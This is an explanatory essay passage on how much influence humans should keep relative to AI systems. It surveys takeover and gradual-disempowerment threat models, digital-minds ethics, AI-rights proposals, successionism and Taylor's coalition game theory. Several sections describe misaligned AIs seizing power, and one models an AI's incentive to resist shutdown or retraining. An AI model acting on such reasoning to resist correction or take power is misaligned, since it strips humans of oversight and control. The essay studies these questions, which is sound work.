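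On Greenblatt's figures, an AI willing to spend anywhere from a billionth to a thousandth of its resources on humans could keep them alive without giving them much influence. That is a wider range than one of Nesov's commenters suggested, who called the arrangement fragile, arguing that a little less goodwill would mean extinction and a little more would give humans real power.

Survival could also take forms that people would not choose. Nesov suggests that the option using the fewest resources might be to scan everyone into digital storage and bring them back when convenient. An AI that spared even less for humans could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He says this would preserve the future of humanity, but on a person-affecting view it would be almost as bad as extinction. Even in a better version, humans might have no direct access to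 the physical world, so they could never harm the AI that hosted them. They could be healthy, long-lived and free to arrange their own society, but have no say over whether it continued.

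## The view that humans must stay in control

Some writers think humans should refuse to depend on an AI's goodwill, even in comfort, for two reasons. One is that people care about governing themselves however well they live. The other is that comfort without power may not last, because people whom nobody needs have little to bargain with.

Suppose an AI could guarantee beyond doubt that it would always treat humans well. Someone who worried only about how long the comfort would last could then stop worrying, but someone who valued self-government for its own sake would object as much as before.

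### Self-government for its own sake

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre opposes building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He writes that whether such an AI treated people well or badly, "the future would belong to it, not us", so good treatment would not answer his objection.

Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, and to hold them strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Developers would build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable but lacks the full combination and stays under human control. He expects such tools to transform medicine and speed up science, so he denies that people must choose between control and the benefits of AI. In Bostrom's calculation, superintelligent medicine gives people alive today about 1,400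 years each. If Aguirre is wrong and tools could deliver only a small part of that, everyone now living would lose centuries of life by staying in control.

He accepts that humans could eventually give up some power. He writes that humanity may one day choose to build more independent systems, but only once it knows how to do so safely, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately decides to.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith holds a similar view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He thinks humanity might one day be right to give part of its power to AI systems, especially conscious, cooperative ones, and that some of them may have just claims to political rights. He denies that humans have "some deep right to power" over the AI systems they build. He worries that humans could lose control before they are mature enough to understand the options and choose well among them.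 On this view, whether a 90% share is acceptable could depend on whether humans chose it knowingly or AI systems forced it on them.

People can also want self-government without wanting the whole universe. Countries govern themselves while sharing a planet, and few of their citizens feel unfree because they don't govern the country next door. They need secure authority over their own affairs. Nine tenths of the reachable universe would leave ample room for that, and a single galaxy might too. A person who values self-government for its own sake could therefore accept a partial share, provided nobody could take it away.

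### Why a comfortable share might not last

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that humans could lose their influence even if no AI tried to seize it. It assumes that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The systems also have to serve people because they cannot run without workers, soldiers and taxpayers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

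Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team testing AI alignment at the company Anthropic, traces democracy to this dependence. States that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025.

According to the paper, this protection disappears once AI can do the work more cheaply. Unemployed workers cannot strike, and a state that gets its revenue from machines has less reason to keep its citizens content. AI may also be better than people at pursuing rewards that already lead to bad results. For instance, a company that profits from compulsive viewing could use AI to make its videos much harder to stop watching.

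**The economy.** *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that its economic step is unconvincing. People would stop earning wages, but by default some would still own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If AIs did earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. For example, if AIs earned half of all income and paid 60% of it in tax, humans would still receive 80% of the total.

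Duvenaud doubts that legal ownership would protect people for long. He told Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. Humans might likewise legally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's without running or understanding it. He admits that he has no decisive argument, and that humans might go on collecting a small rent forever.

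Duvenaud expects the worst of it to come late. People might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grew around them, and the trouble would start when land or energy became scarce. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold, human incomes grow tenfold and the price of land rises in step with the economy. People could then afford only a hundredth as much land. Duvenaud imagines a small community on a single acre that the rest of society comes to see as criminally decadent, because the same resources could support millions of virtual minds. A share that was once plenty could become too small to live on, even if nobody broke a promise.

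To tax AIs on behalf of humans, a government has to be on the humans' side. Duvenaud thinks AI advisers would at first help politicians represent voters better. He also expects every party to promise to protect jobs and then fail, because competition would leave them no workable way to slow automation. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. It would also have lost one reason to let people move around freely, since they would no longer need to get to work. Duvenaud agreed when Wiblin asked whether people would then lose their political freedom because they had become such effective activists.

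He also worries that people would become less tolerant. If everyone lives on payments from a fixed fund, one person can get more only if others get less, so people have a reason to argue that their neighbours' way of life deserves less. But he concedes that they could work together to demand a larger fund.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this as an account of how most people could lose power, but not of how everyone could. A few dozen people would control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment were solved, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of what was coming, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The critic calls the notes very rough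 and based on a couple of days' thought. Even if the guess is right, it will not reassure anyone outside those few dozen people, because nearly all humans would have no influence even though humans as a group had kept their share.

In the past, a culture that stopped its members from working or raising children tended to die out. That check would disappear if machines did the work, so ideas that harm people could spread more easily. The critic calls this a great point but replies that people with money would still choose what to watch and read, that those who fell for harmful ideas would visibly do worse, and that later generations would copy the people who were flourishing.

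The paper also claims that losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. This matters because some of the replies depend on humans keeping their influence in another area. Taxing AIs protects human incomes only if the state still serves humans, and consumer choice protects culture only if humans still have money to spend. The critic acknowledges that very anti-human cultures could develop if people had already lost their economic and legal position. The replies are therefore fairly strong against trouble that begins in one area, but much weaker if all three deteriorate together.

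Duvenaud and the critic disagree less than these exchanges suggest. Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future is one where gradual disempowerment gets partway before alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. The critic finds gradual disempowerment most plausible when AI is partly misaligned, too indifferent to protect human interests but not trying to seize power. That condition might not last, because millions of AIs could be working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed, and they would probably either solve it or be too misaligned to help.

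Even so, the critic constructed a version that seemed more convincing than expected. In it, around 20 companies build the most advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for particular markets. The most useful systems spend some resources on pointless aims of their own, and their owners accept this because the systems still give them an edge over other people. Each owner's share of human wealth grows while humanity's share of total wealth shrinks. More cautious people have to use the same systems or fall behind. Humans could start with 90% of the influence in such a world and lose most of it through choices that each owner made freely.

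### Why the end state would be a catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that humans would eventually be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and calls this an existential catastrophe. The loss would be worldwide and permanent. Human flourishing also takes a lot of resources globally, so people with no power to defend their land, food and energy could plausibly die out.

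The conclusion is less secure if humans keep collecting a small rent, as Duvenaud allows. They would then survive, and whether their loss was existential would depend on how much of humanity's potential they had lost. Someone who sets the threshold at half of all expected value would almost certainly call the loss existential if value rises in proportion to influence, but someone content with one galaxy might not.

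Carlsmith defends a similar conclusion about AI systems that do seek power. His 2021 report multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. The last premise is that permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He gives it 95%, though he says he has not thought about it very much. The first five premises multiply to about 5.4%, and the sixth lowers the result to about 5.1%, so doubts about whether disempowerment would be bad barely change his estimate. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

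Carlsmith supports the premise mainly by arguing against optimism about what the AI systems would do with their power. He finds it implausible that all sufficiently intelligent beings would come to want what is right. A machine built to lose at chess would get better at losing as it grew more intelligent, and would not come to see that it ought to win. He is less sure about other grounds for hope, such as the possibility that intelligent agents might find reasons to cooperate with weaker ones, or that the AI systems might be conscious and enjoy their existence.

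The premise concerns the disempowerment of nearly everyone, so a person could assign it a 95% probability and still be happy with humans keeping a 90% share of influence. Carlsmith discusses shared influence separately and briefly. He imagines a compromise between humans and misaligned AIs after the AIs have gained power that humans cannot take back, or could take back only with terrible losses. In his view, the situation would already be dire, and the arrangement might not hold. AIs with long-term goals that had seized power once would still seek more, and sharing the world with humans would keep giving them chances to get it.

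### Losing the work but keeping the values

Carlsmith has since distinguished between who does the work, whose values direct it, and who or what is valued. When parents hire a guard to watch over their sleeping children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. These usually go together today, because most people work partly for their own benefit, but they can be separate. Carlsmith is confident that humans will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any kind of work. Even then, human values could still shape the future if the AI systems doing the work were pursuing human aims.

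In the simplest version, everyone has an AI assistant that earns money, defends its owner and brings back resources for the owner to use. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption relies on a similar arrangement. Carlsmith calls this picture strange and questions many of its details. He also thinks that even with perfectly aligned assistants, good values could be at a disadvantage, for instance against rivals that care only about consuming resources as fast as possible.

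The guard example also suggests what could go wrong. Parents can direct a guard because they pay the wages, have the law on their side and can hire someone else. If the guard no longer needed the money, was far stronger than the police and had trained the only other guards, the children's safety would depend entirely on the guard's character. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI's character trustworthy, and anyone who thinks it can succeed has much less reason to mind whether humans or AIs do the protecting.

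*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes this further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. The critic compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks that aligned AI could increase people's effective control by getting them more of what they want. This argument has some merit, since patients don't usually feel they have given up control of their lives by following a surgeon's advice. But patients can ask for a second opinion or refuse the operation, and a permanent handover to AI would remove options like these.

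### Measuring who decides

The research organisation RAND has tried to make such losses measurable. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who can together settle a question whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any single member would end this power. They propose tracking how such coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are humans or AIs.

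A committee of five that needs four votes to act shows why these measures matter. With two humans and three AIs, the humans can block any proposal by voting together, because the AIs are one vote short. If an AI replaces one of the humans, the four AIs can pass whatever they like. The human share of the seats falls from 40% to 20%, but humans lose their veto entirely. Even before the change, the two humans could not have passed a proposal on their own.

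Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. Organisations can involve fewer people in a decision, or they can give AIs decision-making power alongside people. In the third way, which they call agenda control, humans still hold every seat on a committee, but an AI chooses which options they see. If it shows them three out of a hundred, they may never learn about the other 97. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that he considers this the most subtle of the three.

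In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That would also describe a handful of human dictators, or a committee that must always be unanimous, so it matters who belongs to the coalition. Boudreaux has in mind a coalition of AIs, and he doubts that humans could get their power back from it. The AIs would have to agree to return it, people might by then have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive.

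*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that people can deal with a slow problem as it appears and will understand it better by then. That works only if they notice it while they can still respond. Boudreaux thinks each decision to delegate could be reasonable, while millions of them add up to a world in which no human is really deciding anything. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each AI handles. These signs can be hard to interpret. If people almost never override an AI, its advice may be excellent or they may have stopped checking.

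Moon and Boudreaux recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and the military, and testing whether an organisation could go back to human decision-making. Their model provides a way to detect the erosion of human agency, but not to estimate how likely or how fast it would be.

### All the influence, or a veto?

Human control can mean that people hold all the influence over the future, or only that they can veto what AI does, for instance by shutting it down. Humans could leave almost every daily decision to AI and still be able to veto any of those decisions, or they could own 90% of the universe and have no veto over what happened in the rest. People who insist on a universal veto might accept the first arrangement but would reject the second.

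A veto is also easy to lose through disuse. British monarchs still have to approve every law, but none has refused since 1708, and a refusal today would cause a constitutional crisis. To use a veto well, people need to understand what they are rejecting, have time to think about it, and have a tolerable alternative. If hospitals, farms and power grids all depended on one AI, a right to switch it off would be of little use. Humans who could only reject bad plans, without being able to propose or carry out better ones, would also have little of the flexible influence they need to reach a good future.

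Duvenaud wants humans to have more than a veto. He told Wiblin that something like existing humans should decide roughly what happens to the rest of the universe. They could choose to fill it with other kinds of beings if they came to think that would be wonderful. Wiblin objected that if some things are valuable whatever humans think of them, machines might bring about a good future that no human had endorsed. Duvenaud answered that what counts as good depends on what is in people's heads, and that humans who stayed in charge could always choose the machines' future if they liked it.

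His estimate of the danger depends heavily on this view. He estimates a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100. If he thought a competitive world full of intelligent beings was good in itself, even one that had replaced humanity, his figure would be only 5–10%.

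## The view that other minds have a claim to a share

Duvenaud bases the lower figure on the assumption that a world full of intelligent beings could be good even if none of them were human. If so, humans who kept every galaxy might be making a mistake or treating someone unjustly. People who think this regard a partial human share as the right target, not just a loss to accept.

Some proponents argue from fairness that AI systems may have interests of their own, and therefore a claim to part of the future even if they are too weak to demand it. Others argue from prudence that a stake in the future might keep powerful AI systems peaceful, even if those systems feel nothing. Still others expect some AI systems to use the universe better than humans would. A person can accept any of these arguments without the others, and they imply very different shares for humans.

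### What humans would owe to digital minds

A being has moral status if its interests matter regardless of its usefulness to others. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what would follow if some AI systems had this status. They expect it to become possible to build "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being from the same resources than any human can.

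They describe nine ways this could happen, and the least controversial is that digital minds could need fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much digital life as human life. Designers might also build minds that enjoy life more. Evolution may have made human pains more intense than human pleasures, because a few moments in a fire could deprive an ancestor of every child it might have had, while no single meal mattered nearly as much. Engineered minds need not have this imbalance.

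On a simple utilitarian view, which aims at the greatest total well-being, humans should give such minds everything and die out once they are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise. If the digital minds got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, a utilitarian would think this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. An ordinary person might think it at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because the human share would still be enormous. It would include 400,000 of the 4 billion galaxies within reach, or one for every 20,000 people now alive.

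If each side counts losing everything as worth 0, people should prefer this split to a contest unless they have more than a 90% chance of winning. The utilitarian should prefer it unless the digital minds have more than a 99.99% chance of winning.

The arithmetic supports a small human share much better than a 90% share, though, because the utilitarian would get almost nothing if humans took 99.99%. Like the epsilon-magnanimity principle, it also assumes that human wants run out. Someone who wanted as many human lives as possible would rate the split at 0.01%.

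These claims arise only once the minds exist. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have reason not to create beings whose needs would outweigh human needs. A person-affecting view supports this, because on that view nothing is lost if a happy life never begins. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of the view also gives people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, a conclusion most people would reject. Many people who value good new lives would call a future without digital minds an existential catastrophe.

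A claim to good treatment also doesn't automatically include a claim to flexible influence. Parents spend money on young children without giving them control of the budget, and humans could likewise keep all the power while devoting most of the universe to happy digital minds. Christiano warns that compassionate people may confuse the two, starting with the argument that the welfare of AI systems matters and ending up defending whatever those systems choose to do.

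It is also unclear whether AI systems will have moral status. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions on the subject, notes that the designs that produce conscious experience might have little or no commercial value, although some AI researchers are already building in features they associate with consciousness. Appearances may also mislead. Christiano imagines an AI that behaves like an automated PepsiCo but is better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubts it looks like a monster.

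Humans could make a very large mistake either by denying everything to beings that suffer or by giving most of the universe to machines that feel nothing. Shulman and Bostrom suggest hedging by reserving something for existing humans even if digital minds would probably make better use of it. The same reasoning supports reserving something for digital minds even if they probably feel nothing, but it doesn't determine how much.

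### The copying problem

Software is easy to copy, which makes equal treatment hard to sustain. Suppose that 8 billion humans and 8 billion digital minds divide resources equally per head, so humans start with half. If the digital minds double in number every year and the human population stays level, humans will have less than 0.1% after ten years under the same rule.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income. A government that paid every mind the same amount would soon have to cut the payment below what a human needs to live, though it could still be enough for a digital mind. If every mind also had a vote, digital minds would control taxation and property law.

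They reply by imagining humans with the same powers. If people could make a baby every few minutes by tipping garden waste into a reactor, societies would surely limit how many they made. Parents might first have to deposit enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their vote with their copies, so that if someone made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. Rules that would be fair to humans with these abilities are arguably fair to digital minds that have them, since the rules do not discriminate against anyone for being made of silicon.

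*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals but then count large numbers of minds as one way to produce them. The difference matters because limits on copying address only the claims that come from numbers. A single mind that got a thousand times as much well-being from each unit of energy as a human does would still have a strong claim. A mind that could have lived for centuries might also have one if its owner deleted it after a few weeks to make room for a newer model.

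Humans could put themselves first, as states do when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution, because people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other human groups. A rule that favoured beings with close social ties would not exclude AIs, since many people may be closer to an AI assistant than to strangers on the other side of the world. Shulman and Bostrom are more comfortable with protecting humans as a minority with expensive needs, whom they compare to the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

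To make that protection last, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. This looks similar to parents genetically engineering their children to be loyal, which many people would object to. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default, and that concern for humans need not interfere with the rest of its life. Bradley and Saad (2025) are less hopeful. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, they argue that if humans create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating unaligned AI that threatens humanity.

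### Trade as a reason for peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that humans would be safer if AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Their argument for these rights doesn't depend on whether AI systems have moral status.

Under present law, an AI's owner can switch it off or retrain it. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to resist, and the owner has a reason to act before the AI becomes strong enough to succeed. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, with illustrative payoffs.

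| | AIs attack | AIs do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side keeps the peace, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, it yields 1,000 instead of 0. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given each 3,000.

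A promise to treat AIs well might not change this. Suppose humans exploit AIs that don't fight back, but give up part of the 5,000 they gain to treat the AIs better. The AIs need more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans need to keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. A transfer of 1,500 would satisfy both. But if humans gained only 3,999, no transfer would work, because giving the AIs even 1,000 would leave humans with 2,999. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans could always gain by breaking it.

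Trade is different because it creates new value. If a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6, both gain from a sale at 3. Humans might trade computing power for a cure for a cancer, and courts would enforce the deal. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from billions of such deals would soon exceed anything either side could seize. For example, if trade added 100 a year to each side's 3,000, each would have 5,000 after 20 years, as much as a successful surprise attack would have brought, and both would keep gaining.

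This favours peace only if both sides are patient and neither expects the other to strike first, because with the payoffs in the table, a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. Humans must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans could do so for longer than many people expect, because an AI's time may become so valuable that the AI pays humans to do simpler work. But that work might not pay enough to live on, as with Yudkowsky's horses.

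Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, AIs would own what they earned, so the human share would depend on the market rather than on a fixed division of the universe. A simple calculation suggests how large a share might be needed to keep an AI from rebelling. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and would get everything if it rebelled successfully and nothing if it failed. It should accept any secure share larger than its chance of success. A tenth of the universe would be enough for an AI with a 5% chance but not for one with a 50% chance, which would want at least half. An AI with modest goals might settle for far less.

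No court could enforce a settlement on that scale. Salib and Goldstein observe that if one side destroyed the other, there would be nobody left to sue, so they rely on many small contracts instead. They also think that owning property would give AIs something to lose, so fines could deter them, whereas an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has little reason to fear punishment. *Beyond Control*, a forum post that builds on their work, likewise calls rights a more robust path to safety than guardrails and duties alone.

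Property avoids the copying problem, because an AI that copied itself would have to divide its wealth with the copy. However, the AI has a reason to keep the peace only if it trusts humans not to take its property back, so the grant has to be hard to reverse, even if it proves to be a mistake. Humans could limit the damage from a mistake by starting with small stakes and withholding political rights, which Salib and Goldstein think are probably unnecessary. But a small stake might not satisfy an AI that could take much more by force.

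Salib and Goldstein see it as an advantage that their argument depends only on AIs' observable behavior. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral status or whether a being must also feel pleasure or pain, and scientists have competing theories of what produces consciousness. Humans also have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, as factory farming shows. But an argument from mutual advantage gives people little reason to protect an AI that can suffer and has no power to resist.

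### Successors worth having

Christiano asks which unaligned AIs, if any, would deserve to inherit the universe. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI 100, a good successor must be worth at least 90.

When he wrote about this, Christiano was very uncertain how much value unaligned AIs would create by flourishing on their own terms. He guessed that this would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building them, though he thought further study could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. At 25%, a future in which humans kept a 90% share and used it as well as possible would contain 92.5% of the attainable value. If humans kept only a billionth, it would still contain about 25%.

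Valuable successors make a loss of influence less serious, but they do not make a smaller share a better bet. Let v be the value of a universe run entirely by the AI, where full human control is worth 1. As before, p is the chance of full control under the risky policy, and q is the chance of keeping a share s under the compromise. The two policies are then worth

v + (1 − v) × p and v + (1 − v) × q × s

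As long as v is below 1, the compromise is still better only when q × s > p. With the earlier numbers and v at 0.25, the value of the gamble rises from 0.80 to 0.85 and that of the compromise from 0.855 to about 0.89. This assumes that an AI that seized power would use its resources as well as one that had agreed to share them, which may be too generous.

The value of v depends on what unaligned AIs would want. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that many people rate futures shaped by such AIs poorly because they picture a paperclip maximiser or assume that the AI's preferences would be random. Barnett bases this partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence even about what people believe. Christiano thinks optimists are also misled, because they compare AIs to children. Comparing AIs to corporations would be just as accurate, and few people would be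 happy for PepsiCo to spread through the galaxies in search of profit.

Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his thought experiment, a civilisation simulates evolution until intelligent aliens appear inside its computers, then gives them control of the real world. If every civilisation at serious risk of extinction did this, after checking that its aliens would have done the same, considerate civilisations would in effect exchange worlds with one another. Christiano calls the scheme completely insane. He uses it only to show that beings with aims of their own could be worth trusting with the future.

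The economist Robin Hanson is more welcoming to AIs. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, and that AIs are literally humanity's descendants because they inherit its culture. One reader replied that people rarely care about descendants as such, but are attached to particular people and to humanity. Nor should people necessarily follow a tendency because evolution favoured it. Even those who see AIs as descendants may wait to see what they are like before handing over influence.

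Successionists go furthest and welcome the replacement of humans by AI, so for them the right human share could be zero. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium in New York on a "Worthy Successor". Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and asked whether AI might carry it further. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher at a major AI company told the reporter that human extinction would be acceptable, because AIs trained on human writing would preserve something of the human spirit. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who says that "we should not resist" succession.

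The Vox reporter objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Successionists could answer that a conscious AI would be someone too. But the split between humans and digital minds is harder for them to answer. If successors could have 99.99% of the universe while humans lived well on the rest, replacing humans entirely would add at most 0.01% to what the successors achieved, so even someone who thinks AIs are vastly more valuable than people would gain very little from human extinction.

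People can also want AIs in charge for the sake of humans. In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander calls this view "handoverism" and distinguishes it from successionism. He imagines soldiers loyal to democracy rather than to any president, or an AI president wiser and more honest than its human opponents. Humans might then make few decisions but receive nearly all the benefits. The idea is controversial even inside AI companies. *Being Against Handoverism* reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, rejects it, but it argues that most AI companies have no better plan and that the only sound alternative is not to build superintelligence.

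Christiano prefers to build aligned AI even if an unaligned successor would probably be good, because that would let humans keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice. They could still hand over most of the universe later, if they came to believe that other minds deserved it or would use it better. But while they waited, they would have to treat the digital minds already living among them fairly, and an AI strong enough to rebel might not agree to wait.

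## Whether a share held today becomes the same share later

Humans who want to think for a long time before deciding how to use the universe need their share of influence to last until they have finished. Jessica Taylor, whose proof Christiano relies on, gives a rule of thumb in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. Taylor expects the fraction of the universe's resources that humans can use to be close to the fraction of power they hold when space settlement begins, unless a disaster such as a severe nuclear winter stops anyone from settling space.

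Shares could still change a lot before then. Taylor's proof shows how much a majority can keep in a single contest with fair rules, but it doesn't account for growth, which over many years can turn a modest lead into near-total dominance.

### A contest over a fixed prize

Taylor sets out the model in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Imagine 100 players, each holding one equal unit of resources. Humans with 99% of the resources are 99 of the players, and an unaligned AI is the other one. All the players choose an action at the same time from the same list, and the rules then divide a prize among them. If s₁ is what player 1 gets, s₂ is what player 2 gets and so on, no player's part can be negative, and

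s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀ = 1

Because the parts always add up to one, a player can gain only if others lose. The division can also depend on an unknown fact about the world, X, such as next year's weather or the number of habitable planets.

The game is symmetric, which means that if two players swap actions, they swap payoffs too, and everyone else gets the same as before. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together. They may choose at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide between two plans. Taylor asks how much of the prize a coalition can get on average, whatever X turns out to be.

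A majority can do well by copying its rival. Suppose the rival coalition has m players and the majority has qm + r. The majority forms q teams of m players each, with r players left over, where r is fewer than m. Each team chooses its actions by the same method as the rival but randomizes independently, so if the rival tosses a coin, each team tosses its own. The r leftover players can do anything.

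The contest now has q + 1 teams of equal size that all use the same method. Since the rules treat every player alike, each team must expect the same amount. Together they can't expect more than the whole prize, so the rival can expect at most 1/(q + 1) of it. Everything else goes to the majority:

majority's expected share ≥ q / (q + 1)

| Majority | Rival | Teams the majority can form | Players left over | Share the majority can expect |
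|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 0 | At least 99% |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 0 | At least 90% |
| 70 | 30 | 2 | 10 | At least 66.7% |
| 67 | 33 | 2 | 1 | At least 66.7% |
| 66 | 34 | 1 | 32 | At least 50% |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 20 | At least 50% |

The guarantee rises in steps because left-over players add nothing to it. Humans with 67 players can form two teams and expect two thirds of the prize. If one of those players joins the AI, humans can form only one team, and the guarantee drops to half. Large majorities lose little this way, since at 90% or above the guarantee is always within one percentage point of the share humans start with.

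The guaranteed 90% share is only an average. It could mean a 90% chance of getting everything and a 10% chance of getting nothing. Someone who would happily accept a secure 90% of the universe might refuse that gamble.

### Why 60% may win only half

A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no strategy can improve on these guarantees in every game. A game with five players, split into coalitions of three and two, shows why. Each player picks red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour share the prize equally. If everyone picks the same colour, all five share it.

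The pair pick different colours, one red and one blue. If the other three all pick blue, the only red player takes the whole prize and the three get nothing. If they pick one red and two blue, red has two players, one from each coalition, and blue has three, so each coalition gets half. The results are the same if the colours are swapped. Three players out of five can therefore get no more than half, even if they see the pair's choices before making their own.

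The same trick works on a larger scale. Suppose 100 players choose among 30 colours, and a minority of 30 players pick a different colour each. Every colour then has exactly one minority player, so if the least popular colours have c players each, the minority gets 1/c of the prize. Since four players on each of 30 colours would take 120 players, c can be at most three. The minority therefore gets at least a third of the prize, and the other 70 players get at most two thirds, which they could already have guaranteed by copying.

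These games are contrived, and in most real contests a side with 60% of the resources would probably win more than half. But the lower figure is the most that can be guaranteed across every symmetric game.

### A share below half

A minority can guarantee itself almost nothing. Taylor shows this with a game in which every player names a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number share the prize equally. Suppose 51 of the 100 players secretly agree to name the same random number. Their number will be the most popular, and each outsider has only a one in 1,000 chance of naming it too. The other 49 players can expect less than 0.1% of the prize between them, and a longer list of numbers would bring their share arbitrarily close to zero.

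People with 49% of the influence, or 10%, might still do well in other contests, but they can't count on it. People with 90% can, if the contest meets Taylor's conditions. Anyone content with a single galaxy has to rely on an AI's goodwill or on a secure agreement, because being able to compete does not reliably protect the weaker side.

The 51 players in the number game also have to keep their number secret. If the other 49 overhear it, all 100 players will name it and each will get 1%. Taylor thinks a small group would find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse, so a majority shouldn't count on secrecy. The copying strategy requires less secrecy because each team has as many players as its rival, and so needs to share its random choices among no more people than the rival does.

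### What a majority has to know

The majority can copy a rival's method only if it knows what that method is. One of Taylor's earlier examples shows why copying is useful and what humans would need to find out. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, but nobody knows which, and people must choose now between solar panels that absorb green light and panels that absorb blue.

Suppose humans have $990 to spend on panels and an AI has $10, of which it spends $6 on green panels and $4 on blue ones. If humans copy these proportions, they spend $594 on green and $396 on blue, and they will produce 99% of the power whether the sun turns green or blue. If they spend everything on green panels instead, they will produce slightly over 99% if the sun turns green and nothing if it turns blue. Taylor suggests that humans also copy the AI's proportions in other choices that depend on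 hard questions, such as which parts of the universe to settle first. Humans can do this without knowing the right answer, as long as they can work out how the AI is dividing its resources.

A majority can in principle do without this information when nothing about the world is unknown. The minimax theorem in game theory implies that if one side in a finite contest of this kind has a good enough reply to every strategy of its rival, it also has a single strategy, possibly a randomized one, that does at least as well against all of them. But humans would have to solve the whole game to find that strategy, which is hopeless for a contest over the long-term future.

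Copying is also harder than the solar panel example suggests. If an AI plans to buy the land around a particular harbour, humans can't buy the same land. They would have to copy something more general, perhaps a rule for finding the most useful land that a buyer can afford. Taylor concedes that it isn't obvious how to infer such a rule from another agent's behaviour, and treats this as an open problem.

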